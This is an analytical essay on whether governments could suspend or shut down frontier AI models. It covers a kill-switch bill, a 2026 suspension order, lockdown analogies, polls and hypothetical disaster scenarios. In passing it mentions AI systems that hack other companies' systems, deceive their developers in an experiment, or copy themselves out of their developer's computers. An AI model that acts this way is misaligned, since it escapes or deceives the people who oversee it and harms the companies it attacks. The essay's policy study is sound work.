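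On 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

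The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that a company defying an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just qualifies, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the model:

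$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million a day

The fine is a much weaker threat to a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic had defied an order for 18 days, the maximum fine would have been $360 million, or about 0.04% of its value at the time.

The House bill would let the government use the power after a developer lost control of a model, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The government could therefore sometimes act before anyone died. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered Fable 5 in June, when the worry was that people might misuse a model that its developer still controlled. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee.

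Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development in the meantime. That pause is the broadest kind of suspension yet proposed in Congress. Reason thinks the list of traits would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

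In an essay published in June, before that month's order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside testers found its risks unacceptable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that the government should also be able to block risky training, and that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

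A rule that companies ask for may not count as override, since a company may be glad to wait 90 days if its rivals must wait too. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford outside testing more easily than small ones. But Amodei was also asking for limits on his own company, and officials could use a power to block training against Anthropic, as they had used the export rules.

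### Whether officials could cut the electricity

Lutnick's order worked because Anthropic switched off its own models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, finds that if a developer could not or would not do this, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut off the electricity both quickly and lawfully, although some discussions of AI emergencies assume that the government could. If companies did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court.

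They are concerned with a moderately dangerous system that has escaped its operator's control, where officials would still feel bound by normal procedures, rather than a catastrophe so obvious that officials would ignore the law. They conclude that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids this criticism because it would make developers build the means of shutdown in advance, but that helps only while a developer still controls its model.

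### The case against broad emergency powers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. But they warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what the order would switch off, and when it would be justified.

The June order had all three problems. One cabinet secretary signed it without a review by other departments. It targeted foreigners but removed the models for everyone, including security teams that used them to protect their own systems. The letter did not explain the danger. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds the free-market objection that all software has flaws that need fixing, so a government that can shut down a model over one flaw could do the same to any AI company at almost any time, whoever reported the flaw.

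The Kill Switch Act is more precise, since it names the official in charge and sets thresholds in deaths and dollars. But "loss of control" is harder to measure than ten deaths. Officials would have to judge it within hours, probably while the developer disputed the facts, as Anthropic did in June.

Supporters of a new law can reply that the government already has an emergency power over AI, and that almost any alternative would be better. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes this argument in detail. Rasser points out that a company with a stake in the market set off the June shutdown through a private call to a cabinet secretary, with no independent check and no public record. He considers that call an example of the industry capture that critics fear in a new agency.

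Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. A minor jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, and the agency would restrict access only for more serious dangers. It would have to publish unclassified findings and give a full written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the company could challenge it in court.

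These rules answer Klaassen and Frazier better than the Kill Switch Act does, because they limit what an order can do and require officials to justify it. Under them, Fable 5 would probably have stayed available for the weekend after Amazon's call while experts checked the claim, and Anthropic might only have had to fix the flaw. But the June suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end before the full written decision was due.

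Seventy-two hours is also little time to judge a frontier model that its developers may have tested for months. Rasser replies that the agency would have to check only one specific claim about a model it had already examined before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body he would build on, has done more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff.

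## The argument from lockdown to an AI suspension

The suspension of June 2026 took two models from one company out of use for 18 days. A government that wanted to halt all frontier training, or all use of powerful AI, would face many more opponents. Some people who favour such a halt point to 2020 as evidence that governments can do it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2020 governments overrode business by closing firms that wanted to stay open.
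2. Four conditions made this possible: visible deaths, existing legal powers, compensation and a promise that the closures would be temporary.
3. A disaster involving AI could bring about the same four conditions.
4. A suspension of AI is therefore politically possible, even if the industry opposes it.
5. Support for the suspension would later erode for the same reasons as support for the closures did.

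The argument is about what governments could do. A suspension might be possible and still be a mistake.

### Krakovna's comparison and the replies

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), written during the first wave, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years. Under the definition she used, world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Gradual change should give governments time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem.

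Krakovna argued that governments had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but were unprepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the disease as no worse than flu. She doubted that a gradual arrival of powerful AI would be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

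She draws a gloomier lesson than the lockdown argument does because she looked mainly at the weeks before the closures, but the two are compatible. Most governments did little about the early warnings, then did a great deal within a fortnight of seeing Italy's hospitals overwhelmed. If they treated AI the same way, they would suspend it only after a disaster, which would be too late if the first disaster were also the worst.

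Other researchers thought the pandemic was a poor guide to AI. They argued that COVID-19 created many new problems at once, whereas the causes of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals would probably be much the same in weak and strong systems, so developers could learn from minor failures. Institutions took about two months to respond to the virus, which would be quick enough if warning signs of dangerous AI appeared several years ahead. Developers can also decide not to build a dangerous system, a choice nobody had with the virus.

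The point about new problems is weaker than it looks, since officials could have foreseen that any respiratory pandemic would cause a shortage of masks. The point about time also has a drawback, as its supporters acknowledged, because a danger that grows over years may never produce the sense of crisis that hurried governments in March 2020.

Krakovna later added evidence on whether governments learn. Britain delayed locking down against the more infectious Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain imposed travel bans over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so they may get better at handling warnings similar to earlier ones.

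Governments seem to do worse with other kinds of warning. Krakovna noted that the possibility of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 had not led to any significant effort to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. President Trump did not order a pause in federal funding for the riskiest such research until May 2025. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* suggests that the public did not turn against American gain-of-function laboratories because the pandemic did not come from them. The essay argues that if an AI laboratory caused a disaster, the response would be closer to the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with severe consequences for anyone building something similar.

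### The "AI lockdown"

A later version of the comparison comes from an online discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. In early 2020 governments could not tell who was infected, so the safest course was to keep everyone apart. Once they had testing and contact tracing, they could isolate only infected people and their contacts, which cost much less. The argument is that developers likewise can't yet tell which advanced systems are dangerous, so governments should impose an "AI lockdown" until researchers understand the risks better.

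A suspension would postpone whatever AGI could do for medicine and the economy. Supporters reply that lockdowns were expensive too, and that societies accepted the expense to fight COVID-19, a far smaller danger than human extinction.

The reply is unlikely to persuade opponents, who mostly doubt that extinction is likely. By contrast, nobody had to prove in March 2020 that the virus could kill. The closure orders also caused only part of the slump, since most of the missing customers were staying away anyway. People are not avoiding AI, so a suspension would cause nearly all of the economic loss. The reply also oversimplifies the history, because European governments had far more tests by the autumn of 2020 and many still closed businesses again.

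### How much 2020 established

Premise 1, that governments overrode business, holds better for Italy's non-essential factories than for restaurants that had already lost most of their customers. The June 2026 order alone shows that a government can stop one AI company against its will. The lockdowns add evidence that a government could stop a whole industry, or stop it for months.

Premise 2, that four conditions made the closures possible, has many exceptions. New Zealand had no deaths when it locked down, Japan had no power to compel businesses to close, and India paid very little compensation. These exceptions help the argument by suggesting that a government facing an AI disaster might also manage without one of the conditions, but they make the conditions less useful for prediction. Brazil's president opposed closures despite thousands of deaths, so even if a disaster created all four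 conditions, a suspension would be possible but not certain.

The list also leaves out the slump in business already under way, which reduced what governors gave up by ordering closures. An AI disaster would similarly reduce what a government gave up by suspending AI only if it frightened users away. It might frighten them away from the model responsible, but a firm that uses AI to do its accounts has little reason to stop because a different model helped someone make a weapon.

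### Whether people would blame AI

Premise 3 holds only if people blame the deaths on AI. In 2020 a laboratory test could show whether a patient had the virus. After an AI disaster, investigators might have to work out what someone asked a model, whether the answer helped, and whether another model or a search engine would have helped as much. In June 2026 Anthropic and the White House disagreed even about a demonstration that had harmed nobody.

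Many people might blame the criminal who used an AI to cause harm instead of the company that made it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

The AI system that causes a disaster may also not be the most dangerous one. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that clear disasters probably won't involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because a system that capable would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to shut it down. Companies with more advanced systems could then say the disaster had nothing to do with theirs.

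*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a reason to think precise blame may not matter. Public dislike held back genetic engineering even though few people understood how it worked, and clumsy regulation often slows industries. Vague blame probably makes it harder to suspend one model and easier to suspend many, because officials who can't tell which model is responsible have to suspend all similar models or do nothing.

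### A few rich companies and many users

To halt frontier training in the United States, the government would need only a handful of companies to obey, but each matters far more to the economy than any bar that closed in 2020. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that AI spending has become a major source of American growth, and that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, about 2% of annual American GDP. Companies build data centres partly to train future models, so a long halt to training would directly threaten some of this investment. That gives the industry more structural power than restaurants or cruise lines had.

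But the public has little trust in the AI industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. If Culpepper is right that business loses influence when the public is paying attention, a disaster would be a bad time for AI companies to ask for leniency. Some might not ask for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A halt that those companies wanted would not override them, though it could still override chipmakers and investors.

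Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. These examples weaken the claim that economic pressure always wins. However, AI has millions of regular users to defend it, which human cloning and strep A vaccines never had.

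Lockdowns spared digital services and relied on them to replace offices and shops, but an AI suspension would disrupt those services directly. The harm to users would depend on what it stopped. When Fable 5 disappeared, people could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor, but an order covering all powerful models would leave them far fewer alternatives. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that shutting down a model could cause serious economic harm or even deaths in some industries, and that developers may become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. A halt to training would spare users, at least at first, because existing models would keep running.

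Compensation would therefore have to go to different people. Furlough paid for hours that staff could not work, whereas staff at a hospital or law firm that loses an AI tool would have more to do. Their employer would need money for extra workers or replacement software, and officials would struggle to check how much the missing tool had been worth. Developers would have the largest losses to claim, but voters who distrust them are unlikely to want to pay them. Many users would also be abroad, and no government is likely to compensate another country's hospitals.

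As in 2020, compensation would probably matter more for prolonging a suspension than for starting one, because firms that depend on AI would run out of ways to cope as it went on.

### Countries that keep going

New Zealand's lockdown protected New Zealanders regardless of what Brazil did, but a country that halts AI training alone is still exposed to systems built elsewhere, and its companies may lose ground to foreign competitors. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

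Grace uses a simple game to question whether racing is always in a country's interest. Two countries decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each country 10 units. If there is no disaster and only one country has built it, that country takes 10 units from the other. The expected result for one country is:

- build alone: −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p
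- hold back while the other builds: −10p − 10(1 − p) = −10
- both build: −1 − 10p
- both hold back: 0

In Grace's example, where p is 0.5, a country gets −1 if it builds alone and 0 if both countries hold back, so it should hold back if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to build, it should build too, because it would get −6 by building and −10 by holding back. With the other numbers unchanged, a country should always build if p is below 0.45 and never build if p is above 0.9. Grace invented those numbers, so the thresholds don't apply to real countries. But the game shows that a country can have a selfish reason to stop if it thinks the danger is high enough.

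*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a moratorium serves a state's own interests if losing control of AI would be harmful enough compared with the other stakes. It adds that governments act on the harm they perceive, which may differ from the actual harm. A disaster would make them perceive more harm, perhaps in several countries at once. Governments also copied one another's restrictions in March 2020 without a treaty, but that was easier because each country's lockdown gave it some protection. A government that let AI development continue while others stopped it could hope to benefit from their restraint.

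### What would take the place of a vaccine

A restaurant closed in 2020 could expect to reopen when infections fell, and vaccines later offered a more lasting way out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a new filter that offered a similar way out for the two models suspended in June 2026. This worked because the complaint concerned one known technique, and engineers could check whether the filter blocked it.

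The fear that AI systems might escape human control has no remedy equivalent to a vaccine. Vaccine makers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counted infections in each group. Developers can test an AI model too, but it may behave well in tests and differently in use. The Quinnipiac poll offered the option of stopping powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", but experts could argue for years over whether anyone had met that condition.

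Some supporters of a halt don't expect it to be short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, possibly for decades. It describes a long moratorium as a stage that could follow the response to an emergency. A government that promised a suspension of a few weeks while planning a long moratorium would be misleading the companies it closed. The Italian survey by Briscese and colleagues also suggests that people comply less when a restriction lasts longer than they expected.

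The discussion under *Doing something once is in general extremely helpful* includes a more modest suggestion, which is to agree on the conditions for lifting or extending a pause. If governments did this in advance, companies would at least know what they had to demonstrate, and an early pause would be more useful as a trial run.

### What Americans say about a pause

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll that month said AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54%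 of Republicans saying so. Only 8% of adults said too slowly.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the question. In the Politico poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that its development should be suspended to reduce the risks, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*. That figure may be higher than Quinnipiac's 30% because telling people that AI is already good enough suggests they would lose little from a pause. People also choose regulation over more drastic options when offered both. In a June survey for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, and wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

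The summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, don't seem to have changed public opinion much. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while YouGov polls found support of 58% to 61%. The polls' questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the later polls show no sign of a sudden rise like the one in support for lockdown.

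None of these figures is comparable to the 93% of Britons who supported lockdown in March 2020. Those Britons were judging an order the government had just issued, while deaths were rising. Respondents to the AI polls were considering a halt that nobody has ordered, and the questions didn't refer to losing tools that they use at work. Edelman's April 2020 question, about saving lives even at greater economic cost, is closer to Quinnipiac's question about safety standards, but accepting slower development is a much smaller sacrifice than closing businesses.

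*Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* gives some idea of how far opinion might move. The study surveyed people about a temporary pause before and after they saw media coverage of AI risk. In the group that changed most, support for a government moratorium rose from 70% to 80%. Asking the same people twice encourages them to change their answers, and 70% is an unusually high starting point. The study also tested only news coverage, so it can't show what opinion would be after a disaster with real victims.

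### Three hypothetical disasters

How well the four conditions hold would depend on the emergency. The table compares a disaster with victims, which investigators can trace to one model, a near miss in which nobody dies, and harm that builds up slowly across many systems.

| Condition | Many deaths, one model | Near miss | Slow, diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths | Yes | None | Perhaps many, but hard to see |
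| Legal power | Usable against one company, doubtful for an industry | The same, with weaker grounds in court | No sudden emergency to declare |
| Compensation | Little needed if other models stay available | Little needed for a short, narrow order | Mainly for workers who lose their jobs |
| Promise of an end | Credible for one known fault, not for all models | Credible if engineers can fix the fault | Hard to make |
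| Fails first | Promise of an end | Visible deaths | Visible deaths |

Suppose a small group uses an American company's AI model to help make a pathogen that kills 3,000 people, and investigators find the conversations in the company's records. The government could order the company to withdraw the model that day, and few voters would object. Extending the order to other AI companies would be harder, because they would say that the fault lay in someone else's product. When aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, other airliners kept flying.

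They would have trouble saying so if tests showed that their models gave the same help. Gaps in the law might not protect them then, because governments acted on doubtful legal authority for months in 2020, and Sweden's parliament passed a new closure power in about two weeks. The promise of an early end would fail first, because ministers could not say what evidence would prove that every such model was safe.

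An order would also achieve much less if the developer had already published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because no company can switch off every copy once thousands of people have them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down systems is relatively simple while they are confined to data centres.

In the near-miss scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, and engineers catch it before it does any damage. The missing condition is visible deaths. Officials issued the June 2026 order without them, so they can act on a demonstration alone when they are dealing with one company and have a power they think they can use. A wider suspension would be harder to impose. When OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, members of Congress responded with a bill, and the industry kept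 working.

AI Impacts defines a "warning shot" as an event that causes a global catastrophe and so makes people more concerned about future ones. An event that raises concern without such harm is a "warning sign", and people can argue about what a sign means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says safety researchers had once agreed that evidence of a model deceiving its developers would be a reason to shut everything down. When an experiment at Anthropic produced such evidence, experts disputed whether it was what they had feared, and no shutdown followed.

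*Warning shots* is more hopeful about action without a disaster. It argues that politicians could wait for a disaster before acting in the past because their own lives were not at risk, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. That would strongly motivate a politician who believed it, but many evidently don't, or think falling behind China is the greater danger.

Slow harm could kill more people than a near miss would have and still attract less attention. Suppose bad advice from chatbots causes one extra death a year for every million users. With a billion users, that is 1,000 deaths a year, or fewer than three a day. Each would look like an ordinary suicide or a missed diagnosis, and researchers might need years to find the pattern. The condition that deaths be visible would again be the first to fail, this time because people wouldn't notice the deaths that occurred.

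*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of AI incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with diseases. It labels the phase of widespread, persistent harm "Endemic Unmitigated" and recommends investigating such harm immediately. It also warns that the media can exaggerate incidents that go viral but do little damage. Better monitoring might make slow harm visible, but a steady number of deaths rarely leads a government to declare an emergency, as seasonal flu shows.

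Ordinary legislation is a more likely response to slow harm. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to AI has reason to vote on the issue even if nobody dies. Such laws take months or years to pass, which gives companies time to lobby.

The middle case is the most worrying for anyone hoping for a timely warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

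### Whether a suspension would erode in the same way

Premise 5, that support for a suspension would erode as it did for the closures, is probably right about the erosion but not its timing. In 2020 people could judge the danger from daily death counts, and they became less cautious as the numbers fell. A successful AI suspension would produce no comparable measure. If nothing happened for three months, supporters would say that the suspension was working and opponents that it had never been necessary. Users would also miss their tools from the first day, whereas many restaurant customers were in no hurry to return. Pressure to lift an order against widely used models would therefore build sooner. A halt to training might last longer, because it would not take away tools that people already use.

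Critics of lockdown fear instead that such an order would never end. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers claimed in the name of safety, and that proposals for AI oversight carry the same danger. Governments did lift both the closures of 2020 and the June 2026 order, but outside many American states they seem less ready to give up the power to impose such restrictions. Those states cut back their emergency powers, while Japan and Victoria extended theirs, and the US government can still suspend Anthropic's models again.

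A suspension could also weaken while still in force. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as powerful chips spread, algorithms keep improving and developers release dangerous models. If training a given model takes less computing each year, an order that binds only the largest companies will stop a shrinking share of dangerous work. China's lockdowns failed in a similar way once Omicron arrived.
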